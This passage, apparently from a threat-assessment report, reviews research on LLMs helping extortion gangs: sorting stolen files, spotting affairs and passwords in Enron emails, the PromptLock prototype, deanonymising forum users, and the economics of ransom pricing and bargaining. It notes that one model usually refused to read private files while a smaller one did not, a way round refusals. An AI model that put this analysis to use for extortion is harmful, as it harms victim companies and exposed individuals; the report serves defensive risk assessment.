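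If precision is low, somebody in the gang has to read many harmless files to find the damaging ones. Low recall reduces the gang's leverage because it misses damaging files. That may not matter if the gang has found plenty of other material, but it matters a great deal if the gang missed the only damaging file. Recall is harder to measure than precision because researchers have to know how many damaging files exist. They know this if they planted the files themselves, but rarely if the archive is real.

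A model's precision, the share of flagged files that are actually damaging, depends on how rare damaging files are. A hypothetical model that catches nine out of ten damaging files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 14 files in a folder of 500 with ten damaging files, and most of the 14 would be damaging. In an archive of 100,000 files with the same number of damaging ones, it would flag about 1,000, nearly all harmless. A good score on a small test set can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would sort the files from a large theft.

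### Passwords and an affair in the Enron emails

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used public emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a stand-in for stolen data. The collection holds about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees.

The researchers first compared how well LLMs and Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional tool, found secrets that have a recognisable form, such as passwords and card numbers. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords at a precision just under 70%, while an LLM found over 600 at a precision above 95%. If those counts include only genuine passwords, a person checking the results would have discarded about 130 false alarms from the conventional tool and about 30 from the LLM.

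The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection. The cheapest suitable LLMs of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra expense would pay for itself if a password were worth more than $0.40. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of passwords, because people emailed them far more freely when the Enron emails were written.

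The LLM's advantage over the conventional tool was much greater in some languages. Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 documents from the collection, half of them containing passwords, and used software to translate them into ten languages. The conventional tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but it found roughly 100 fewer passwords in Japanese, and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The LLM's count varied by no more than 6% in any language. These results are some of the best evidence for SentinelLABS's argument that LLMs let criminals search files in languages they cannot read. However, a Russian-speaking gang looking for passwords in German files would have lost little by using the conventional tool.

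Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails together and described the people he or she wrote to. It concluded that one trader was married to a woman he discussed groceries and errands with, and was having an affair with a coworker he flirted with and arranged to meet. Carlini and colleagues confirm that this was correct. A keyword search would probably have missed the affair, because the evidence lay in the contrast between his messages to his wife and those to his coworker.

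Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that reliably found the affair, and running it over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Carlini and colleagues used a simple profit equation to weigh such costs, and judged their attacks too expensive to be profitable for the time being. They were thinking mainly of malware that infects large numbers of ordinary people's computers. If searching the whole collection cost $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, which is a lot to spend on each victim when there are a million of them. For a gang hoping to get $550,000 from Ostrey, $3,000 would already have been a small expense in May 2025.

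The affair is only one example. Nobody has a complete list of the secrets in Enron's emails, so the share the model found is unknown, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how often it made false accusations about the other employees. The emails had also been public for over 20 years, so some may have been in the model's training data. Finally, the affair could be used to blackmail one trader, which is different from extorting Enron.

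### Photographs, recordings and scanned pages

Stolen drives also hold files other than text, and Carlini and colleagues got uneven results with these. The weakest result came from LAION, a public collection of five billion images from the web. They used the model Qwen-VL-72B to search a random million of them. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but 187 of those were harmless, including stock photos and mock credit cards. Only 12, or about 6% of the flagged images, contained real sensitive information. At their estimate of one cent per image, the search cost $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful find.

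A random sample of the web is a hard test because hardly any of it is sensitive. Models did better on 540 photos that one of the researchers had taken in 2024. Llama 3.2 Vision described the photos and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The summaries included relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice. A company's file server probably has a higher share of sensitive files, such as scanned passports, than the web, but a lower share than a personal photo collection.

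Enron's phone recordings are closer to what an extortionist would want from a company. Google's gemini-exp-1206 processed 680 of them, about 23 hours of audio, for no more than $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which the speakers seemed to be inventing reasons for a power outage, though again nobody knows what it missed. Few people would listen to 23 hours of calls hoping to find such evidence.

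Scanned pages gave the clearest comparison with older software. In the 83,741 pages about the Kennedy assassination that the US government released in March 2025, an LLM found 708 genuine social security numbers with a precision of 92.3%, even though it refused to transcribe 1,067 of the pages. A standard text-recognition program followed by the conventional search tool found 142.

### Ransomware 3.0 and ten planted files

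*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, August 2025) tested a whole attack on a machine that the attacker had already entered. The prototype, built at New York University, had an LLM survey the machine, pick out sensitive files, choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note. The researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download.

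The researchers set up three kinds of machine: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, every set containing ten planted sensitive files. Since they knew which files were sensitive, they could measure recall:

| Machine | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
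| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Average | 63% | 69% |

Raz and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on the controller because its sensitive files were critical to operating equipment but not necessarily private. Recognising such a file may require reading its contents, but the models chose from a list of file names.

Choosing files by name makes the test easier than real triage. The planted files included "Family_SSN_List.csv" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv", while one of the harmless files was called "cat-829.jpg". A person could sort a list like that in a few minutes. The test included nothing like a damaging email in a large archive. Raz and colleagues give no figure for precision, so a model that also flagged half the harmless files would have scored just as well.

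They also report that the larger model succeeded at this step, which they define as finding all ten files, in 90 to 100% of runs. That is impossible if, as the table shows, it found an average of 48% of the files on the controllers, so the averages are safer to use.

When the models had to open the files they had chosen, the larger one usually refused, citing privacy. It completed this step in 10% of runs on the server, 20% on the personal computer and 40% on the controller. The smaller model completed it in at least 90% of runs. A gang would have had to choose between the larger model's better judgement and the smaller model's lower refusal rate.

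Raz and colleagues judged the ransom notes only by reading them, and counted every note as a success. They describe typical notes as addressing the victim by name, listing the sensitive files and explaining why those files mattered. But in the one run they document closely, the larger model had refused to read the files, and they say the note was therefore not personalised. It is unclear how many other notes had the same problem. No test subjects read the notes, and nobody compared them with notes written by people. The researchers write that personalised notes make victims more likely to pay, but their experiment could not show this because it left out negotiation and payment. They also did not test whether a model could choose a sensible sum.

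They estimate that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5, a model they did not test. That covers handling a list of a few hundred files and reading some of them, so it doesn't indicate what reading Ostrey's 600 gigabytes would cost.

### The prototype that became PromptLock

Many people first heard of this prototype as real malware. The security firm ESET (2025) found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, named them PromptLock and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the New York University team had uploaded the files during routine testing without clearly marking them as academic work. The university's engineering school says in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET learned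 of the mistake two days later.

ESET had been more careful than some of the coverage. In its original announcement, it said that nobody had seen PromptLock in an attack and that the software was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. After hearing from the researchers, ESET added a correction but kept the label "AI-powered ransomware", which is a fair description of the software. But PromptLock was a laboratory experiment, so it is not evidence that criminals were using such software in 2025 and does not belong in a list of AI-assisted attacks.

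### Lawyers' document reviews

Prices have probably fallen a good deal since these tests. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a given level of LLM performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. If that rate continued, a job that cost $3,000 in May 2025 would cost roughly $80 to $950 in December 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the Enron test with current models, so the best evidence about what newer tools can do with a company's files comes from lawyers.

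Each side in a lawsuit may have to search its own files for documents relevant to the case. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of aiR, an LLM tool from the legal-software company Relativity, on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An extortionist would hope to find evidence of violations or reckless disregard in a drug company's files.

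Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the LLM review took one lawyer 18 hours, while a team of 24 people using an older machine-learning tool spent 1,123 hours. The LLM found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. But only 28.6% of the documents the LLM flagged were relevant, compared with 39.2% of those the team flagged.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and found no real advantage for the LLM. They argue that the original comparison was uneven because the team's result included only documents that a human reviewer had confirmed, while the LLM's had no such filter. The difference essentially disappeared when they applied the same rule to both. They also trained an older kind of machine learning model on 2,000 documents that reviewers had labelled. It matched the LLM and ran in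 seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation.

This objection to the LLM is serious for a law firm considering buying one, but weaker for a gang, because someone has to label the 2,000 documents. Redgrave's team got through about 40 an hour, so labelling would take about 50 hours of reading by people who understand English business documents, and gangs have been short of such people. An LLM needs no labelled examples, but it does need good instructions, and a lawyer spent 18 hours on Redgrave's review.

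The precision of aiR also varies from case to case. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared it with human reviewers on a different set of documents and found 89% recall and 85% precision. Results were more mixed when the tool had to identify which issues a document concerned. That harder task is closer to extortion, because a gang must know why a document is damaging to make a specific threat. Neither Cameron nor Cormack and Grossman name the LLM inside aiR, so the Redgrave result applies only to a commercial product as of mid-2026 and can't be tied to a particular model.

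People also disagree about which documents are relevant. In the Redgrave study, an expert and the review team agreed on only 32% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. The expert later changed his mind about ten documents after reading the LLM's reasons, and Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the LLM had corrected him or merely persuaded him. Lawyers have a written definition of relevance, but "damaging to the victim" is vaguer, so scores for extortion triage would depend even more on who marked the documents.

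Cameron's broader criticism is that the study tested only yes-or-no labels, not summaries or narratives, which are harder to score. FulcrumSec's reports to its victims were summaries and explanations, so even a perfect score on Redgrave's test would not show that such reports are accurate.

### Hidden clues and missing names

The Enron affair came to light because a model combined clues that meant little separately. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), from researchers in Singapore, measures a simpler version of this skill with 5,000 invented messages containing groups of two to four clues that together reveal something private. A hotel guest who asks for a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and the grams of carbohydrate in each meal probably has diabetes, though no single request shows it. The researchers built the test for software that warns people before they send such a message, but a thief would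 look for the same clues.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall, with full credit only for finding every clue in a group. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested without special training, scored 75.4. On a sample of 200 messages, people working unaided scored 23.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 60.1. When the same people could revise their answers after seeing Claude's, they scored 53.7. This is the best evidence that recent models can find implied secrets in text better than people can.

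This result probably overstates what the models could do with stolen files. They received the sender's true profile along with each message, so they already knew the private fact and only had to find the clues to it. A thief would have to discover the fact as well. LLMs also helped to write the messages and judged which clues were revealing, which may favour other LLMs over people. Finally, each group of clues was in a single message, whereas the evidence of the affair was spread over many.

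Gangs that want to avoid monitoring would have to run a model themselves, and small models did badly. Gemma-4-12B scored highest among models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, with 24.2. A smaller model reached 79.8 after training on the benchmark's own messages, so size alone does not explain the low scores. Nobody has shown that such training would help with a real company's files.

A related skill is putting names to anonymous records. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and had it search the web for their real names. It identified 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. In another test, several models worked together to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, with GPT-5.2 making the final check. They matched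 45.1% at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

These users had publicly linked their own accounts, and the researchers removed the links for the test. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find. The method also needs plenty of text. In a test on Reddit film discussions, it linked only 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

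A gang would have much more leverage if LLMs could restore the names in coded trial records like those FulcrumSec stole from Novo Nordisk. But these experiments are weak evidence that a gang could do this, because coded medical records contain little of the casual detail that identified forum users. The experiments are more relevant to long free-text documents, such as interview transcripts. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the names were right.

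### Persuasion without a threat

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an LLM's ransom note gets more money than a person's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing LLMs with people on other kinds of persuasion. On average, LLMs were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between studies, so LLMs may do much better or worse than people in some situations. The studies also predate the models of 2026.

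Donation appeals may be one of those situations, and they at least involve money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people read charity posts written by GPT-4.5 or by humans and could donate part of a $0.10 bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals did better than the human ones, whether or not they were tailored to the reader. But giving a few cents to charity is very different from paying half a million dollars to a criminal. A company's managers will usually take days to decide on a ransom, with advice from lawyers and perhaps a professional negotiator.

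How much specific detail helps is the more important question for extortion, because sorting the stolen files adds that detail to a ransom note. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines this for phishing, using LLM-written messages with four increasing levels of information about the recipient's workplace. Participants knew the messages were simulated, and they reported how convincing they found them and what they would do. Even a strong effect would be hard to apply to extortion, because workplace detail makes a false story believable in a phishing email, while in a ransom note it proves that the sender has the files. A few genuine documents attached to a badly written note might prove that equally well.

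Negotiation experiments have a different limitation, because the other side is usually a machine too. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), LLMs bargained with each other over supply contracts while each kept some information private. More capable models captured more of the available value and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. This suggests that a current model would negotiate ransoms better than the model behind GLOBAL's chatbot in 2025, if the chatbot used one. But an extortion victim can only limit a loss and has to decide whether to trust a thief's promise to delete the data, whereas both parties to a supply contract can gain from it and expect the other to deliver.

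### Ransom pricing

The closest experiment to ransom pricing is *PrefBench* (2026), in which LLM sellers negotiate with simulated buyers whose preferences they cannot see. It treats reaching an agreement and pricing well as separate skills. This is sensible because a seller, or a ransom negotiator, could close every deal by asking for too little. However, a simulated buyer pays whatever its programmed preferences allow, so the test cannot show how a frightened company would respond to a demand.

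The evidence that personal data helps sellers set prices is better for ordinary shops than for extortion gangs. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which browsing histories alone gave a good approximation of the most a shopper would pay, and other research in which personalised prices substantially raised sellers' profits. Shops can learn what customers will pay because they see large numbers of purchases, whereas a gang sees at most a few dozen payments, from companies with little in common. A gang might learn from stolen accounts how much Ostrey could afford, but not how much its managers would pay to keep its contracts from being published.

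Work on ransoms themselves has so far been theoretical. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models ransom negotiation as a game of alternating offers and calls the subject underexplored. Its only experiment measures how long it takes to run a cryptographic protocol that would let the two sides bargain without revealing their private figures.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates how AI might change the size of a ransom, but its figures come from panels of LLMs playing the part of experts. Some of the LLMs started from a ransom of $550,000, and others from $165,000, which is the same ransom multiplied by a 30% chance of payment. Their estimates therefore differed more than threefold before any effect of AI was included.

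Sorting stolen files has been studied more than writing demands or setting ransoms because it is easier to test. Researchers can use public archives or planted files, and they have done so repeatedly, though never with files from a real theft. They can ask volunteers to read a message, but they can't ethically frighten a company into paying, so the evidence on extortion messages is thin and comes mostly from research on charity and fraud. To test pricing, researchers would also need to know what real victims were willing to pay, and there appears to be no published experiment in which an LLM set a ransom and anyone checked the figure.

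## Whether break-ins or payments limit criminal income

Nobody has measured how much using an LLM to sort stolen files or set the price adds to a ransom, but economists have modelled what a gang loses by not knowing its victims. How much AI could add also depends on whether a gang lacks break-ins or the capacity to exploit them. Another way into a company adds little for a gang that already has more break-ins than it can exploit, but may add a lot for one that pursues every victim it reaches.

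### What cheap reading does to the profit equation

Carlini and colleagues, who ran the Enron tests, use a simple equation for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

*value = (profit per exploit × number of victims affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a computer. A criminal pays for it once, however many victims it reaches. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have tended to attack popular software. This gave them too many victims to study individually, so they made money from all of them in the same way, usually with ransomware.

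Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 and gets a criminal into 1,000 home computers. A standard ransom brings in an average of $40 per computer, since most owners refuse to pay, and the attack loses $10,000. If the criminal has an LLM read the files for $20 per computer, about what the Enron search would have cost per employee, demands based on what it finds raise the average to $100. That leaves $80 per computer after the cost of reading, and the attack earns $30,000. If reading cost $70 per computer, the attack would lose $20,000. Cheaper reading can therefore make an attack profitable even if the models get no better.

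LLMs can also reduce the last term in the equation, the cost of getting in. Carlini and colleagues spent $270 to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 little-used browser extensions. It flagged 54 as potentially vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19. So the equation alone does not show whether AI will help criminals more with breaking in or with making money afterwards.

The equation also fits the extortion of companies less well than attacks on home computers. Gangs often buy access to companies one at a time, so the cost of getting in grows with the number of victims. For simplicity, Carlini and colleagues assume that criminals can exchange time for money, which means a gang short of negotiators would hire more. But if trustworthy people who read business English well are hard to find, as they probably were for Conti, the number of victims a gang can handle is a separate limit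 that the equation doesn't include.

### Charging each victim a different price

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) treats a gang as a monopolist that sells victims their own files back. Each victim has a willingness to pay, which is the most they would hand over, and pays if the demand is no higher than that. This limit depends on how much the files are worth to the victim, what backups they have, how much they trust the gang and how reluctant they are to give criminals money.

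A gang that charges every victim the same ransom has to choose between larger payments and more of them. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at the University of Kent how much compensation they would want for losing all the files on their computers. From the answers, they calculated that the most profitable single ransom would be about £950. About 10% of victims would pay it, and the gang would collect an average of £99 per victim. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the average would fall to about £60.

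At £950 the gang gets nothing from the other 90%, many of whom would have paid less, and undercharges those who would have paid more. If it knew each victim's limit, it could set each demand just below it. The average answer in the survey was £547, so individual prices could in principle bring in more than five times as much per victim as the best single price. That is an upper bound, because the survey answers were about compensation, and people usually want more in compensation than they would pay. When asked what they would pay to get their files back, people gave an average of £276.

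In 2017 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought that individual pricing was "a long way off". They knew of one early attempt, by the operators of the Shade ransomware, who spied on victims' finances through a remote-access tool to estimate what they could pay. They considered this a poor method because it was slow and hard to scale, and it made the criminals easier to trace. An LLM that reads stolen financial records on the gang's own computer would largely remove all three drawbacks.

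*An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020), a later version of the work, estimates that better strategies would roughly double the criminals' profits and raise the average loss per victim from about £150 to £250. However, according to the paper, its approach suits attacks that hit people at random better than attacks on chosen organisations, where the criminals already know more about the victim. Conti was already varying its prices in 2021 by setting demands as a percentage of revenue. For a gang like that, AI would only improve on existing price differences, so the gain should be smaller than the survey figures suggest.

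### What the gang and the victim do not know

A gang can estimate from a company's revenue roughly how much it can afford to pay, but not how much the stolen files are worth to the company. In *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023) point out that a gang lacks the inside knowledge to judge how sensitive the files are. The files may also be in a language the gang doesn't read, or too numerous to go through. LLMs can help most with these last two problems.

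The model has two kinds of victim, those whose data would badly damage their reputation if published and those whose data would not. A victim will pay at most the damage from a leak plus the cost of recovering without the decryption key, minus the legal and other costs of paying a criminal. The gang doesn't know which kind of victim it has, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose half of a gang's victims would pay up to $600,000 to prevent a leak and the other half up to $400,000. If the gang demands $600,000 from everyone, only half pay, and it averages $300,000 per victim. If it demands $400,000, everyone pays and it averages $400,000. If it knew each victim's limit, it could demand that amount and average $500,000. Not knowing the limits therefore costs the gang 20% of what it could have earned. In the examples that Meurs and colleagues worked out, this loss ranged from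 nothing to just over 20%.

A gang that charges every victim the same ransom loses more when a few victims have far more to hide than the rest. If one victim in five would pay $2 million and the others $400,000, the gang averages $400,000 per victim at either price. If it could identify the victims who would pay $2 million and charge the others $400,000, it would average $720,000, or 80% more. The benefit of triage therefore depends on how much victims differ in what they would pay, and nobody outside the gangs has good figures for that.

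These examples also assume that a gang learns exactly what a leak would cost the victim by reading the files, but an LLM can miss the damaging file or misjudge how much the managers care about it. A gang can also learn about a victim by bargaining, which the model behind these examples rules out. A company that quickly offers $300,000 reveals something about the most it would pay, even if the gang has read none of its files.

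The victim often cannot tell whether the gang took any data, because the intruders may have deleted the logs or nobody may have set up the monitoring properly. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) analyse the ambiguous and often deceptive signals that gangs send about data theft. They conclude that gangs will most likely send apparent proof whether or not they have the data, so victims should treat such claims with caution.

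With LLMs, a gang that has stolen data can produce detailed proof of the theft with little effort. But the proof also lets the victim see what the gang took, and a company may stop negotiating if it learns the gang has only old price lists.

### Bargaining and patience

Economists often model bargaining as a series of alternating offers in which delay costs both sides something. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply this to ransoms in their 2017 paper. They measure each side's patience with a discount factor, which is how much a dollar next week is worth to that side today. If the gang knows the victim's limit and has no costs of its own, its opening demand should be:

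*limit × (1 − victim's factor) ÷ (1 − gang's factor × victim's factor)*

Suppose Ostrey's limit is $600,000 and the gang's discount factor is 0.99, because it has other victims and can wait. If the gang has stopped Ostrey's production line, a week's delay is expensive and Ostrey's factor might be 0.90. The formula then gives about $550,000, close to the limit. If the gang has only copied files, Ostrey is still making valves and may be able to wait as easily as the gang. With both factors at 0.99, the formula gives about $300,000.

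A gang that only steals data therefore starts from a weaker position, even if the most the victim would pay is the same. Files that would do harm if published raise that maximum but do not make the victim less patient. That may be one reason extortionists such as the GTG-2002 operator set deadlines of two or three days, since a believable deadline makes waiting risky.

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues argued that it is in a gang's interest to build a reputation for never lowering its price, because if one victim gets a discount, future victims will hold out for the same. Gangs have mostly bargained anyway. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) covers 237 negotiations whose transcripts had become public. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20 to 40%, and about a third of their victims paid, while LockBit 3.0's average discount was under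 8%, and fewer than 7% of its victims paid.

The gangs may have had different kinds of victims, so the comparison doesn't prove that discounts caused the payments. In their statistical analysis, Meurs and colleagues found that the size of a discount made no clear difference after accounting for the number of messages the two sides exchanged. But the comparison does suggest that haggling is a normal part of the business and that a gang needs people or software to do it.

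Negotiating with one victim takes time that a gang could spend on others. Meurs and colleagues therefore expect gangs to set a fixed price when the likely ransom is too small to justify negotiating. A cheap chatbot would change that calculation for small victims. A dental practice that might pay $5,000 may not be worth a human negotiator's time, whereas Ostrey always would have been.

### Why a promise to delete data is hard to believe

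A gang that encrypts files sells something the victim can test. The gang can unlock a sample file before payment, and after payment the victim soon finds out whether the key works. An article in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks on the game theory of ransomware suggests that technology may make a gang's promise to decrypt believable.

Victims have no similar test for whether stolen data has been deleted. The gang can easily copy the data, and a video of files being deleted shows only that one copy is gone. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* models a gang that can collect a ransom, sell the data, or do both. Selling the data after collecting the ransom brings in extra money, so the gang has a reason to break its promise. Coveware, a company that helps victims recover from ransomware, found that some victims who paid could still have their data published (Krebs on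 Security, 2020). LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid.

A gang's main reason to keep its word is that it wants future victims to pay. There is some evidence that this incentive works. In a separate set of 481 attacks, Meurs and colleagues found that at least 9 of the 119 victims who paid faced further demands, but none of those demands involved data the gang had failed to delete. A quiet sale of the data would be much harder to detect, though. Reputation also matters less to a gang that expects to close or change its name soon, and RUSI's commentary notes that many criminal groups have split up in the past couple of years.

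A victim will pay less if it doubts that the attackers will delete the stolen files. Suppose a leak would cost Ostrey $1 million, and its managers think there is a 60% chance that paying will prevent one. Paying is then worth at most $600,000 to them. If they read an LLM's report and conclude that a leak would cost $1.2 million, their limit rises to $720,000.

But the gang could also use the same report to advertise the data to a buyer, as FulcrumSec did with Avnet's. If that lowers the managers' trust in the gang from 60% to 50%, their limit falls back to $600,000 and the gang has gained nothing. A gang cannot easily use better analysis of stolen data to make its threat more serious without also making its promise to delete the data less believable.

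RUSI's Lyne and MacColl think AI may help criminals make money from the large stock of stolen data they already hold, which includes data from companies that paid. If a gang openly exploited data it had been paid to delete, other victims would have less reason to trust a promise of deletion.

### When extra break-ins are worth nothing

The effect of a limit on how many victims a gang can handle is easiest to see with a simple formula:

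*income = (break-ins or the number of victims the gang can handle, whichever is smaller) × chance of payment × average payment*

Suppose a gang carries out 20 break-ins in some period, a quarter of its victims pay, and the average payment is $400,000. Each victim the gang handles then brings in $100,000 on average. The table compares a gang that can handle only eight victims with one that can handle 30.

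| Gang | Break-ins | Victims it can handle | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of capacity | 20 | 8 | $800,000 |
| Same gang, twice the break-ins | 40 | 8 | $800,000 |
| Same gang, twice the capacity | 20 | 16 | $1.6 million |
| Short of break-ins | 20 | 30 | $2 million |
| Same gang, twice the break-ins | 40 | 30 | $3 million |
| Same gang, twice the capacity | 20 | 60 | $2 million |

An AI that finds new ways into companies would not help the first gang, but one that sorts files and answers victims could double its income. The second gang would benefit only from the AI that finds new ways in. Doubling its break-ins would raise its income by only half, because it can handle no more than 30 victims.

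AI can also increase the average payment, which raises income whatever a gang's capacity. If better triage and pricing raised the average from $400,000 to $500,000, income would rise by 25% in every row of the table. A gang short of break-ins would therefore benefit from an LLM that made its threats more persuasive, but not from one that only saved its negotiators time.

The formula understates the value of extra break-ins because it assumes the gang chooses which victims to pursue at random. Suppose one company in ten would pay $1 million and the rest about $333,000, which still averages $400,000. Twenty break-ins would include two of the richer companies. A gang that can handle eight victims and knows which two are richer will pursue both, along with six others, and earn $1 million instead of the $800,000 it would earn by choosing at random. With 40 break-ins, it can pursue four richer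 companies and four others, and earn about $1.33 million.

More break-ins can therefore benefit even a gang that can't pursue every victim, provided it can tell which ones to pursue. The Ethiopian attacker tried to do this with a "Goldmine" ranking of 14 companies. AI that ranks victims and AI that breaks into networks would each make the other more valuable.

### How often victims pay

The example's 25% chance of payment is close to the rate Meurs and colleagues found. They studied 481 attacks from 2019 to the start of 2023 in which the victims had either reported the attack to police or called in an incident-response firm, and 24.7% of those victims paid. Verizon's more recent figure implies a rate of about 30%, but the two samples are too different to show that payment has become more common.

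Average payments are much less certain. Meurs and colleagues cite Coveware's figures, in which the average rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Verizon's median was $139,875. A few very large ransoms can pull an average far above the median, and the two organisations see different victims. The example's $400,000 lies between Verizon's median and Coveware's 2025 average, but a gang that mostly attacks small firms would earn much less.

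About three-quarters of victims refuse to pay, so better extortion could in theory raise income a lot. If AI raised the share who pay from 25% to 35%, a gang's income would rise by 40% without another break-in. But some victims refuse for reasons that have little to do with how well the gang negotiates. Meurs and colleagues found that victims who could fully restore their systems from backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. An LLM cannot remove those backups, but it may find a stolen file that gives such a victim another reason to pay.

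### Which limit real gangs face

Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals have never lacked access, partly because so many organisations have weak security that the supply of potential victims is effectively unlimited. They also point out that ransomware became a major business in the late 2010s without much new technology. Criminals switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, tailored their demands, divided the work among specialists and collected payment in cryptocurrency. For these reasons, Lyne and MacColl doubt that AI tools that find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, will greatly increase the number of ransomware victims.

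Cl0p's trouble managing its MOVEit victims, the best example given, shows that a gang's capacity to handle victims can limit its income. But few gangs ever get a thousand victims at once, so the example is weak evidence about a gang that breaks into three companies a month.

A gang can run short of break-ins even with an unlimited supply of weak companies, because someone still has to find a way into each one, take over accounts and copy the files. Whether that work or the extortion takes longer will vary between gangs. A gang that uses LLMs to handle three times as many victims may run short of break-ins for the first time.

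The transcripts offer some support for the idea that gangs are limited by how many negotiations they can handle. By Meurs and colleagues' figures, about 53 of the 237 negotiations ended in payment, and about 38 of those took more than 50 messages. None of the 43 negotiations with ten messages or fewer ended in payment. Victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so extra messages do not necessarily produce payments. Still, a gang that wants to be paid must be able to sustain long conversations with several victims at once.

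Conti's low wages are a reason to doubt that capacity was a serious limit. In the example, each additional victim is worth $100,000 to a gang with unused break-ins, so such a gang should have tried hard to recruit. Capacity could have remained the limit only if suitable people were hard to find even for good pay.

The fees criminals charge each other are another clue. Anubis and DragonForce advertised help with extortion for large fees. If criminals really pay those fees, many of them must have access they cannot exploit well on their own. But nobody has reported how many criminals accepted the offers.

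According to Lyne and MacColl, Black Basta's members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, fixing their tools and checking stolen email addresses. These early discussions suggest that unread files were not the gang's most expensive problem, since its members might otherwise have tried ChatGPT on those first. But they may not have trusted it with stolen data, or the models of the time may have been too weak or too expensive to read hundreds of gigabytes.

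Lyne and MacColl argue instead that adoption is slow because criminals rarely change a method that still makes money. They expect gangs to adopt AI agents widely only if existing methods become much less profitable. A sustained fall in payments could therefore do more to spread AI-assisted extortion than a better model would.

On balance, the evidence suggests that some criminals are limited by how many good break-ins they can get, and others by their capacity to turn break-ins into payments. Capacity is probably the limit for gangs that exploit one flaw in many companies at once, and for lone attackers such as the Ethiopian, who is not known to have earned anything from his break-ins. An established gang with its own negotiators may instead be short of good break-ins. Lyne and MacColl are probably right that many criminals make poor use of the data they steal, but some gangs could still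 be limited by a shortage of break-ins.

### SaferAI's model of AI-assisted attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how AI changes the damage from cyberattacks. Most of the team's core members work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Three involve data extortion. In one, a small group steals data using purchased passwords. In the other two, a larger gang uses ransomware and also steals files, targeting small companies in one scenario and large companies in the other.

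For each scenario, the researchers multiplied four numbers: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated these without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had the AI of October 2025, or a future AI able to complete every task in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

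Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, and repeating that for every scenario would have taken too long. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

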